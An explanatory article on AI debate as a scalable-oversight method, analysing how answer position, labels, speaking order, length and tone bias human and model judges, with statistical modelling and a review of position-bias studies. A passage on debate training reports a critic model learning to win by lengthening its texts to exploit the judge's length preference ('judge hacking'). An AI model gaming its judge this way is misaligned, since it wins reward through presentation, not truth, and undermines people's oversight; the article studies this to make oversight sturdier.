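# How answer position, speaking order, length and tone affect judges of AI debates

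## How an AI debate is judged

AI debate is a method for checking the answers of an AI system that knows more than its judge. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and the judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Debate is one approach to what researchers call scalable oversight, the wider problem of how people can keep supervising AI systems whose work they can no longer assess without help.

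Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from training on human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what people rate highly. This works as long as people can recognise a good result, even if they could not produce it themselves, but it fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong in a way people cannot see. In the proposed method, the two systems therefore keep answering each other until the point still in dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

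In its basic form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads everything and decides which debater wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction, for instance that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing". After training, the system can give its answer, as in the second step, without holding a debate. The judge's verdicts still affect that answer because the system was trained on them.

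Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater facing an equally able opponent should do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues supported it with an analogy from the theory of computation, in which the judge is a procedure that can carry out only fairly short calculations (technically, calculations in polynomial time). Such a judge can settle the class of problems known as NP by checking one submitted solution, and the class PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, and it includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The judge sees only one line of argument, but because both players chose the strongest moves available to them, that line is evidence about all the lines they did not take. The theorem shows that a suitable judge exists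 for each such problem, but Irving and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to find out whether people or language models are suitable judges.

### From the proposal to experiments

The paper tested debate with images of handwritten digits instead of language. Two players saw the whole image, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players named their digits in advance and then picked the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. The players' moves had no tone and were all the same length, so the test could provide little evidence about how presentation affects a judge.

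In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one. In most later experiments with language, researchers instead take a question with a known correct answer, add a wrong answer, and assign one of the two to each debater, which lets them compute the judge's accuracy. They also need a judge who knows less than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges picked the correct answer 84% of the time.

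Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on the same kind of task. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. The gain shrinks when no text is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested model judges on nine tasks. On text questions with no hidden source, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debates about little-known technologies raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while results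 for weaker models ranged from improvement to decline.

### Consultancy, the comparison with one debater

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a condition without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to a debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, and the judge asks questions before deciding. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the judge knew only that the consultant might be arguing for either answer. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy could hold as much text as a round of debate.

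They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, where raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. Judges were right 74% of the time, ten points less than in debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy in consultancy was 78% for human judges and 54% for models, which is barely better than chance. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, since half the consultants are assigned to argue for a false answer. But the judge's situation is an ordinary one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position.

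### One debate and five features

In an invented example, a judge must decide why the pump at a village waterworks stopped one Tuesday night. The two possible answers are a power cut and a blocked water intake. Two copies of a language model, Alice and Bob, have the waterworks' forty-page log, which the judge has never seen. Alice must argue for the power cut and Bob for the blocked intake, which is the correct answer.

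Alice opens with the log entry for 23:10, when the lights went out in the control room a few minutes before the pump stopped. Bob replies that the pump has its own diesel engine (page 12), and that a workman cleared weed from the intake at six the next morning, just before the pump started again. Alice answers that the engine was due for a service that week (page 31), so the pump must have been running on mains electricity. Bob quotes page 33 to show that the mechanic had postponed the service until the following Monday. The judge picks the blocked intake as the cause.

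Five things could have been different without a word of the log changing.

The question put to the judge lists the two answers in order, so the blocked intake may come first or second. This is its answer position. It also has an answer label, such as A or B, or Pro or Con. Because people usually list A before B, an experimenter who wants to know whether position or label affects the judge has to vary them separately.

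The third factor is speaking order, which is easy to confuse with answer position because both involve a "first". Alice may speak first even though her answer, the power cut, is listed second. Changing the speaking order in this debate would also change what the debaters say, because if Bob opened with the weed, Alice would have to begin by responding to it.

The remaining two features, length and tone, concern how the debaters write. Bob's last reply is one sentence long. Bob could stretch it to 150 words by describing the mechanic's letter and repeating the point twice, but this would give the judge no further reason to believe it. Bob could also change the tone by writing that page 33 "suggests" the engine was running, or that it "proves beyond dispute" that it was, or by using the vocabulary of an engineer's report.

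### Who can answer whom

The waterworks debate was sequential, so Bob saw each of Alice's texts before replying in the same round. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write at once and see only the texts of earlier rounds. Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats, using three rounds by default. The table shows which texts the opponent can still answer in a three-round debate.

| Text | Simultaneous debate | Sequential debate, Alice first |
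|---|---|---|
| Alice, round 1 | Bob, in rounds 2 and 3 | Bob, in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
| Bob, round 1 | Alice, in rounds 2 and 3 | Alice, in rounds 2 and 3 |
| Alice, round 2 | Bob, in round 3 | Bob, in rounds 2 and 3 |
| Bob, round 2 | Alice, in round 3 | Alice, in round 3 |
| Alice, round 3 | nobody | Bob, in round 3 |
| Bob, round 3 | nobody | nobody |

In the sequential format, Bob has three turns to answer Alice, but Alice has only two to answer Bob and cannot reply to his closing text. If page 34 of the log recorded that the mechanic changed his mind and came on the Tuesday after all, Alice would have no turn left in which to quote it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) describes the same two asymmetries, though how much they affect verdicts is a separate question.

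The simultaneous format treats the sides alike, but it takes more rounds to resolve a disagreement. In the first round, Alice would cite the lights and Bob the weed. Bob could bring up the diesel engine only in the second round, and Alice the overdue service only in the third. Bob could then cite the entry on page 33, which settles the matter, only in a fourth. If the debate had three rounds, the judge would be left with a misleading claim from Alice that Bob could have refuted with another turn.

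Irving and colleagues foresaw that turn-taking might favour one side. In their pixel game the second player had a theoretical advantage, and with six pixels the honest player won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. One of their remedies was to have both sides make their statements simultaneously. Another was to hold two debates with the order reversed and let the judge decide who did better overall, which doubles the reading. The third was to give one side extra points, as the board game Go does for the player who moves second, but this requires judges who give graded scores. They also warned that the method is failing if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate, which researchers can detect by asking for the judge's opinion along the way.

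The debate format also determines what an experimenter can test. In a simultaneous debate, the two texts within a round don't depend on each other, so an experimenter can print Bob's above Alice's without changing a word. This changes only the reading order, which is the order in which the judge reads the texts. Khan and colleagues had their model judges assess every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. This can't be done with a sequential transcript, because Bob's replies would come before the claims they reply to.

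Real protocols often mix simultaneous and turn-based writing. Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their openings at the same time, then take turns. They held back each round's texts until both were ready, because a debater defending a falsehood often takes longer to write, and the delay could give the judge a clue.

### What a debater can choose

The protocol assigns answer position, answer label and speaking order, so Bob cannot move the blocked intake to the top of the list or claim the last word. He does control the length and tone of his arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It treats speaking position as part of the debate's design and instead manipulates the style of the arguments, for example by making them wordier or adding jargon. Across the four manipulations, human judges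 shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used the manipulated style, whether or not that side was right.

The line between what the rules set and what a debater controls is not perfectly sharp. A debater who cannot choose to speak last can still save its best evidence for the last turn, which is presumably one reason to forbid new evidence in rebuttals, as Liu and colleagues did. A word limit restricts a debater's choice of length, but the debater can still decide how much of the allowance to use.

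The distinction matters most when the verdict is used as a reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker model (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). One debater solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. The judge votes eight times, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes, so if six votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then makes whatever won the votes more likely next time, regardless of why the judge voted as it did. If a confident tone wins the critic two extra votes, its reward rises by 0.25, the same as if a sound objection had won them.

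A judge's preference for the answer listed first also distorts the reward, but it gives the debaters nothing to learn if the experimenter shuffles the positions, since each side benefits about as often as it suffers. If one role always speaks last, however, a preference for the last speaker favours that role every time. Debaters can also exploit a preference for long answers by writing more. In preliminary runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's texts grew substantially until it won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for length, a behaviour researchers call judge hacking. Most debate experiments involve no training, so they can reveal a weakness in the judge but not whether a debater would learn to exploit it.

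In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) urged researchers to study human judges in debates where people play both debaters and the judge, because debaters trained only to win might amplify a weak judge's biases. They also wanted social scientists to find out whether people judge better when debaters must keep to calm, factual statements, and acknowledged that the opposite might be true.

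## How a presentation effect is measured

Suppose a judge reads 200 debates. In 100 of them the correct side comes first, and the judge picks it 93 times. In the other 100 it comes second, and the judge picks it 69 times. The arithmetic is the same whether "first" means listed first, printed first or speaking first, and for length and tone, "longer" or "more confident" replaces "first".

This judge's accuracy is 93% when the correct side is first and 69% when it is second, a gap of 24 points. The mean of the two, 81%, is the balanced accuracy. The judge chose the first side 93 times when it was right and 31 times when it was wrong, which is 124 of 200 verdicts, or 62%. When the correct side is first in half the debates, this share always equals 50% plus half the gap. An experimenter can therefore find the gap without knowing any correct answers, by showing the judge every debate in both orders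 and counting the verdicts for whichever side came first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a comparison of 21 model judges, defines position bias as the distance between that share and one half, which is 0.12 for this judge.

In a swap test, the judge sees each debate in both orders. The test also measures consistency, the share of debates on which the judge picks the same answer both times. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported consistency for early model judges. It also reported the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, which matters because an inconsistent judge can choose either the first side twice or the second side twice. The share of debates with two verdicts for the first side, minus the share with two for the second, equals the accuracy gap. If the rules allow ties, a stable judge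 should also repeat its ties after the swap, as *LLMAdBench* (2026) specifies.

### Discrimination and side preference

A simple model from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies decisions made on uncertain evidence, shows how these numbers are related. After reading a debate, the judge has an impression of how far the arguments favour the first side. This impression averages d when the first side is correct and −d when it is wrong. Impressions are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The judge then adds a constant b, its side preference, and picks the first side if the total is above zero.

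Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The judge picks the first side with probability Φ(d+b) when that side is correct and Φ(b−d) when it is wrong. In the second case the judge is right whenever it does not pick the first side, and 1 − Φ(b−d) equals Φ(d−b). Hence:

- accuracy with the correct side first = Φ(d+b)
- accuracy with the correct side second = Φ(d−b)
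- balanced accuracy = ½[Φ(d+b) + Φ(d−b)]

The table gives the results for a judge with d = 1.

| Side preference b | Accuracy, correct side first | Accuracy, correct side second | Balanced accuracy | Verdicts for the first side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 15.9% | 57.9% | 92.0% |

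The two accuracies also determine d and b. Each accuracy equals Φ(x) for some value of x; d is half the sum of the two x values, and b is half their difference. Accuracies of 93% and 69% give d ≈ 1 and b ≈ 0.5, so the judge in the opening example is the one in the table's second row.

Psychologists use the same model for people who must say which of two intervals contained a faint signal. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) explains that a preference for one interval inflates accuracy when the signal is in that interval. That paper's measure of sensitivity is √2 times the d used here, so a value of 1 means 76% correct on its scale and 84% in the table. *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, a study of listeners comparing pairs of tones, uses a measure twice as large as d. *BayesJudge* (2026)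 uses swapped pairs to estimate a position parameter much like b for each model judge.

### Why balancing does not bring the accuracy back

Researchers usually put the correct side first in half the debates and second in the other half, so that the average is fair to both sides. The judge's preference for the first side still causes extra mistakes. At b = 1, it raises accuracy by only 13.6 points when the correct side is first, because a judge who is already right 84% of the time has little room to improve. It lowers accuracy by 34.1 points when the correct side is second. Averaging the two halves leaves balanced accuracy 10.3 points below that of an unbiased judge.

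Judging every debate twice doesn't recover those points either if the judge gives only a verdict. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders and call everything else a tie. If a coin toss settles the ties, expected accuracy is still exactly ½[Φ(d+b) + Φ(d−b)]. Disagreement between the two readings does show which verdicts to distrust. With d = 1, b = 1 and independent random scatter at each reading, the two verdicts agree on half the debates, and 97.7% of the agreed verdicts are correct.

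Position bias can be corrected more fully when a judge reports how strongly it leans, because adding its scores from the two orders cancels b. In the model, this restores accuracy to at least 84.1%. How much a real judge gains depends on how strong its position bias was. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had AI judges grade answers on scales whose score options appeared in varying order, and averaged ten readings per item. Compared with ten readings in one fixed order, balanced orders detectably improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, chiefly for the judges with the strongest position bias. The difference was inconclusive in the other four.

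A 50% share for the first side can also be misleading. If a judge has b = 1 on half the topics and b = −1 on the rest, the first side wins half the verdicts overall, yet balanced accuracy is 73.9% on every topic. This could happen in practice, since *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the direction of the preference varies with the task, even within one model. Consistency would reveal the problem, so it is worth reporting next to the share.

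### Close cases

The same side preference has a larger effect on hard debates than on easy ones. With b = 1 again, when the arguments leave the judge with no idea who is right (d = 0), the first side wins 84% of the time, and swapping the sides changes an answer's chance of winning by 68 percentage points. The change is 48 points at d = 1 and 2 points at d = 3, where one side is plainly right.

The preference is most unfair to the second debater in a toss-up (d = 0), but it doesn't lower the judge's accuracy there, because the judge is right half the time whatever its preference. The preference lowers accuracy most in debates of moderate difficulty, around d = 1, and by only one point at d = 3.

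This also makes figures from different test sets hard to compare. By Norman and colleagues' measure, the same judge, with b = 1, would have a position bias of 0.34 on toss-ups and 0.01 on debates with d = 3. Zheng and colleagues chose a hard test, in which the same model had written both answers to each question. Shi and colleagues found, across 15 model judges, that the difference in quality between two answers strongly affected consistency.

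### Inconsistency without a preference

A judge can change its verdict after a swap because its judgments vary randomly. In the model, a judge with d = 1 and no side preference gives the same verdict in both orders on only 73% of debates if the random scatter is drawn anew at each reading. If the scatter comes from the debates and the judge reacts identically every time, consistency is 100%. The two accuracies are 84.1% in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell the two kinds of judge apart.

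The remedy is to repeat the judgment with the order unchanged as well. Shi and colleagues ran three such trials per question before interpreting any swap. The amount of noise depends heavily on the settings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked each of two models 29 questions, 50 times per question, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the question. But he shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of that variation may be a position effect. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives a cleaner baseline. With the models' temperature (which controls how random their output is) set to zero, one judge had a flip rate of 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other.

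That paper rules out position bias for the pair of systems it compared because the same system won all ten reruns in both orders. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the model the better side keeps its majority in both orders whenever b is smaller than d. A large position bias can therefore go unnoticed when one side is clearly stronger. The paper cautions that the quality difference could hide an effect that would show up between closely matched systems.

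Repeatability is weak evidence of validity. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks the first answer will repeat every verdict perfectly. A judge that passes a swap test can also be inaccurate, since it may prefer the same wrong answer in both orders.

### Weighing the words or writing better ones

In a hypothetical set of sequential debates, the second speaker wins 55% of the time. The judge is right in 78.8% of debates when the correct debater speaks first and in 88.5% when the correct debater speaks second. These results have two quite different explanations.

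The judge may give more weight to whatever it read last. In that case, the model fits the figures with d = 1 throughout and b = −0.2, a mild preference for the second speaker. Alternatively, the judge may have no preference, and the second speaker may write better arguments because it has seen more of the debate. In the waterworks debate, for example, Bob could bring up the diesel engine in his first text because Alice had already blamed the power cut. Under this explanation, b = 0, and d is 1.2 when the correct debater speaks second and 0.8 when it speaks first. Both explanations predict the same accuracies, so running more debates of this kind would not show which is correct.

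The two versions call for different responses. In the first, the judge is defective because it treats identical words differently depending on their position. In the second, the judge responds properly to a better case, and the rules of the debate cause the imbalance. The imbalance may still be worth correcting, but retraining the judge would not help.

Swapping fixed texts tests only the first explanation, the judge's weighting, and is possible only in simultaneous debates. Rerunning a sequential debate with Bob speaking first also changes which debater can respond to the other, so a change in the verdict could reflect either effect or both. An experimenter could isolate the advantage of writing second by always printing Bob's text last and varying only whether he had seen Alice's before writing it.

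Even swapping fixed texts can change several things at once. If the swap moves Bob's text to the top, moves his answer to the top of the list and changes his label from B to A, then b is the sum of three possible effects.

### When the order and the item change together

Suppose that 100 judges read the waterworks debate, always with the power cut first, and 70 of them choose it. They may favour whichever answer comes first, or they may find the power cut more plausible because the lights went out minutes before the pump stopped. We cannot tell which, because the power cut was first for every judge. Statisticians call this confounding. To separate the two explanations, half of the judges need to see the blocked intake first.

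Confounding can also inflate a judge's score. The test set RewardBench originally had the better answer in position A for every item, so a judge that always answered A would have scored perfectly. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions before using the test set.

Assigning the order at random roughly balances strong and weak answers across positions when there are hundreds of debates, but can't be relied on to do so when there are only a handful. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, each of the four stories kept one speaking order throughout, so comparing the two orders also means comparing two of the stories with the other two.

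A small number of debates also makes the error bars too small if every verdict is treated as independent. Suppose 400 people each judge one of four debates, with 100 readers per debate, and half of the verdicts are correct. Treating the verdicts as 400 independent observations gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. But some debates are easier than others, and if accuracy varies between debates with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over four of them has a standard error of about 10 points. Recruiting another 4,000 readers for the same four debates would barely reduce it. The mistake is especially tempting with model judges, because a thousand extra verdicts on the same text cost so little.

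The standard correction is to treat related verdicts as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests of language models. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages, and only 1.1 times as large on another reading test. The size of the correction depends on how similar the results within a cluster are, so an experimenter has to compute it from the data. Laubrock (2026) applied the same principle in *Represented but misread*, a study of how well models recognise AI-written text. One of his collections has 103 newspaper segments from only 14 source articles, so he computed error bars by resampling whole articles, together with everything derived from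 them.

Showing each debate in both orders helps here as well. The experimenter can subtract one accuracy from the other within each debate, which removes differences in difficulty between debates. The order effect itself still varies from debate to debate, so measuring it takes many debates. Corrected formulas can't make up for having too few debates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable below a few hundred data points, and that the clustered versions fail too.

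## Answer position and answer labels

Most evidence on answer position comes from outside debate. Since 2023, researchers have compared chatbots by having a language model judge which of two finished answers to a question is better. The two answers don't respond to each other.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, so that the two answers were of similar quality. Three judge models then compared each pair in both orders. The default prompt called the answers Assistant A and Assistant B. A second prompt changed these names to test whether the judges favored an answer for its position or its name.

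| Judge | Names in the prompt | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | changed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | changed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
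| GPT-4 | changed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 was the most consistent judge, but its verdict depended on the order of the answers for about a third of the questions. In those cases it favoured the first answer six times as often as the second. Changing the assistants' names made almost no difference to GPT-4, so it was favouring the position. Claude-v1's strong preference for the first answer disappeared with the new names, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that it favoured the name "Assistant A". GPT-3.5's preference for the first answer fell by 11 points, which is weak evidence of a name effect in a sample of 80 questions.

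Adding three worked examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but made each judgment four times as expensive. Zheng and colleagues did not adopt this as their default, partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

The order of the answers can decide which chatbot appears better. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge its own answers against those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. By choosing the order of the answers, they could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of 80 queries.

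### Fifteen judges compared

Shi and colleagues ran the swap test on a much larger scale, with 15 judge models and more than 150,000 evaluations. They used MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues' question set) and DevBench (a set of software development tasks). On MT-Bench, the judge compared answers from each of 30 models with Vicuna-13B's and had to pick a winner. On DevBench, the judge compared answers from ten candidates with human solutions and could declare a tie.

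The study reports three measures:

- **Repetition stability** is the share of identical repeated trials that give the most common verdict, averaged over questions.
- **Position consistency** is the consistency measure from the previous section.
- **Preference fairness** gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 (always for the first answer) to +1 (always for the second).

Repetition stability was measured over three trials per question, so a judge that tossed a coin between two options would score 0.75 on average. Most of the capable judges scored above 0.85, and GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MT-Bench. With three trials and two options, the chance that two identical trials disagree is twice the difference between the score and 1, or 6% for GPT-4. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the answers swapped positions, so random variation explains only about a third of those changes.

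When there are only two answers, the formula for preference fairness reduces to the difference between two counts, divided by the total number of pairs. If p inconsistent pairs favour the first answer and r favour the second, the raw score is r × r/(r+p) − p × p/(r+p), which equals r − p, and rescaling then divides this by the total. Shi and colleagues present the measure as more fine-grained than a simple count, but that isn't so for two answers. If the judge can't declare a tie, the score is also the accuracy gap from the previous section with the sign reversed, so a score of 0.22 corresponds to a 22-point advantage for the second position.

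The table gives the results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
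| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

Which position a judge favours depends on the judge and the task. The Claude 3 models favoured the second answer, whereas Claude-v1 had favoured the first under the default names. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second answer on DevBench. The early reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, was no more consistent than GPT-4 on MT-Bench and about as consistent on DevBench.

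With three answers instead of two, the share of consistent verdicts on MT-Bench fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. This is partly because the judge had to pick the same winner in all three arrangements to count as consistent.

Shi and colleagues found that a clear difference in quality makes judges more consistent, but part of this relationship comes from how they measured the difference. They computed each candidate's win rate against its opponent, counting ties and inconsistent verdicts as half a win, and took the distance from 50%. Inconsistent verdicts therefore limit how large the measured difference can be. For example, a candidate can't reach a win rate of 90% if more than 20% of the verdicts are inconsistent. An independent measure of quality, such as human ratings, would make a better test.

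Comparing the two studies supports the finding. On MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs in Zheng and colleagues' study, where one model wrote both answers, and on 82% in Shi and colleagues' study, where different models wrote the answers. The studies also differed in whether the judge could declare a tie, so answer quality may not explain the whole difference.

### Exchanging the answers in a debate

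Khan and colleagues tested position in actual debates by swapping the two answers. The swap changed the order in which the answers were listed, their labels and the reading order, but left the arguments the same, so the test measured the combined effect of all three changes. In the waterworks debate, the same swap would make the blocked intake answer A and Bob Debater A, and his text would come first in every round.

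The judges in the experiment were GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B. Khan and colleagues report that swapping the answers' positions could change a judge's accuracy "dramatically". They show the size of the change as error bars on a chart of accuracy for 47 questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias under every protocol, and GPT-4-Turbo had a smaller one. The researchers suggest that weaker models guess because they are poor at weighing arguments.

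One of these protocols was a baseline with no debate. The judge saw only the question and the two answers, so swapping the answers changed only their order and labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias of the models here too, which means a model can show a position bias without any arguments to read.

The researchers also measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence by the probability it gave to the letter it chose. They expected this to be near 50% whenever swapping the answers changed the verdict, since such verdicts should be close calls. Average confidence was lower in these cases, but in 25% of cases the model was more than 98% confident even though it reversed its decision. High confidence is therefore not enough to identify the verdicts that will stay the same after a swap. GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, could not be tested this way because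 it always chose A.

Khan and colleagues averaged each model judge's results over the two orders to deal with the bias. They warn that without this step a judge's accuracy could look higher than it is, which would distort the comparison with human judges. In their tournaments between different debaters, they also made the debaters exchange sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. This required new debates, unlike the position swap, which reused the same transcript.

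### Why a model might prefer a position

One explanation is that some models are more likely to produce a particular label, whichever answer it stands for. Claude-v1's response to the changed names is the clearest evidence, because Zheng and colleagues changed the names without changing the answers. GPT-4-Base always chose A, which fits this explanation, but A was also the first answer, so its choices could equally reflect a preference for the first position.

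Judges can also favor an option because of its place in a list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, six judge models graded one text at a time, and the order of the score options affected their choices across four datasets. This setup nearly isolates the effect of answer position, but choosing a score is a different task from choosing between two debaters.

Another possible cause is the way a model processes text. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias could come from the training data or from the left-to-right design of language models, in which the representation of each word depends only on the words before it. The first answer can therefore affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. This asymmetry could favor either answer. Shi and colleagues found that prompt length had very little to do with position bias, which is evidence against the idea that judges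 lose track of the first answer in a long text. They also mention remedies that alter a model's internals, which outsiders can't apply to closed commercial models.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether position affects a model's reasoning as well as its final choice. Models chose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw, and often picked the original in one order but not in the other. In those cases, a separate model checked whether the explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw. It did in over 86% of cases for the more capable models, and in 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The correct choices were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, and a model could find the flaw in one order but still choose the flawed design in the other.

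This suggests that the order influences what the model notices. It isn't conclusive, because a model might first favour a position and then find good reasons for a choice that happens to be right. But even when models chose correctly in both orders, several were less confident and reasoned at greater length when the original design came second. This strengthens the case, because a habit of answering with a particular letter would not obviously have this effect.

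### Does reasoning reduce the bias?

If position bias came from choosing too quickly, asking a model to reason before it answers should reduce the bias. This is one of the few proposed remedies that researchers can test directly, since they only have to change the prompt.

Results are mixed on whether an intermediate step, such as written reasoning, reduces judges' position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the scores judges gave the same pair of answers in both orders. The average squared difference between the two scores was always smaller without written reasoning, even in settings where the ordinary average difference was larger. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, so reasoning produced more cases of extreme position bias. But when judges ranked a whole list, the method with an intermediate step had the least bias.

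*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a larger effect in four small models making economic choices. Asking for reasoning raised the estimated position bias from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.384 to 1.520 in Ministral 3 8B and from 0.717 to 2.134 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen 3 8B, the estimate went from 0.305 to −1.141, so the preference changed direction and became stronger. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may justify an initial preference instead of correcting it. The experiment shows that asking for reasoning does not reliably reduce position bias, although it tested economic choices rather than debate judging.

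### How close the contest is

A judge's side preference influences the verdict more when the contest is close, as the formulas with d and b in the previous section show. The closeness doesn't explain why the judge has that preference.

Judges that may declare a tie often do so when the two answers are identical. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always returned a tie in this case. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found the same with two copies of a plain text, presented in both orders. An order effect appeared only when one of the texts contained what looked like citations. The paper concludes that the effect depends on the citations and is not a general position bias.

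That conclusion may be too strong. A judge can recognise identical texts and declare a tie without weighing them, so the test can't rule out a preference between two different but equally good texts. The test also doesn't carry over easily to debate, where the two sides never submit the same text and the judge usually has to choose a winner.

### Measurements on newer judges

Position bias was still common in judge models tested in 2026. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test set, compared twelve judges and found that on average only 64.8% of their verdicts stayed the same when the order of the two texts was swapped. The judges picked the first position in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second for 4.2%. The bias was strongest when they compared the relevance of two texts and weakest when they compared how natural the texts sounded. The 64.8% average is almost identical to GPT-4's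 65.0% in 2023, but this is weak evidence about progress because the judges and the texts were different.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found an even higher rate of change, with a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of pairs. To interpret such figures, the paper considers a judge that ignores the content and picks the first position with probability q. The winner changes if the judge picks the same position both times, which has a probability of q² + (1−q)². This is 50% for a coin toss, and any preference for a position raises it, so in this model random choice alone cannot explain a rate above 50%. The rates for the Llama and Qwen judges were below 50%, so their changes could be due to noise or to a milder position bias. The Gemma judge's rate was much higher, and the paper estimates that about 88% of its choices in a single order simply followed the first position.

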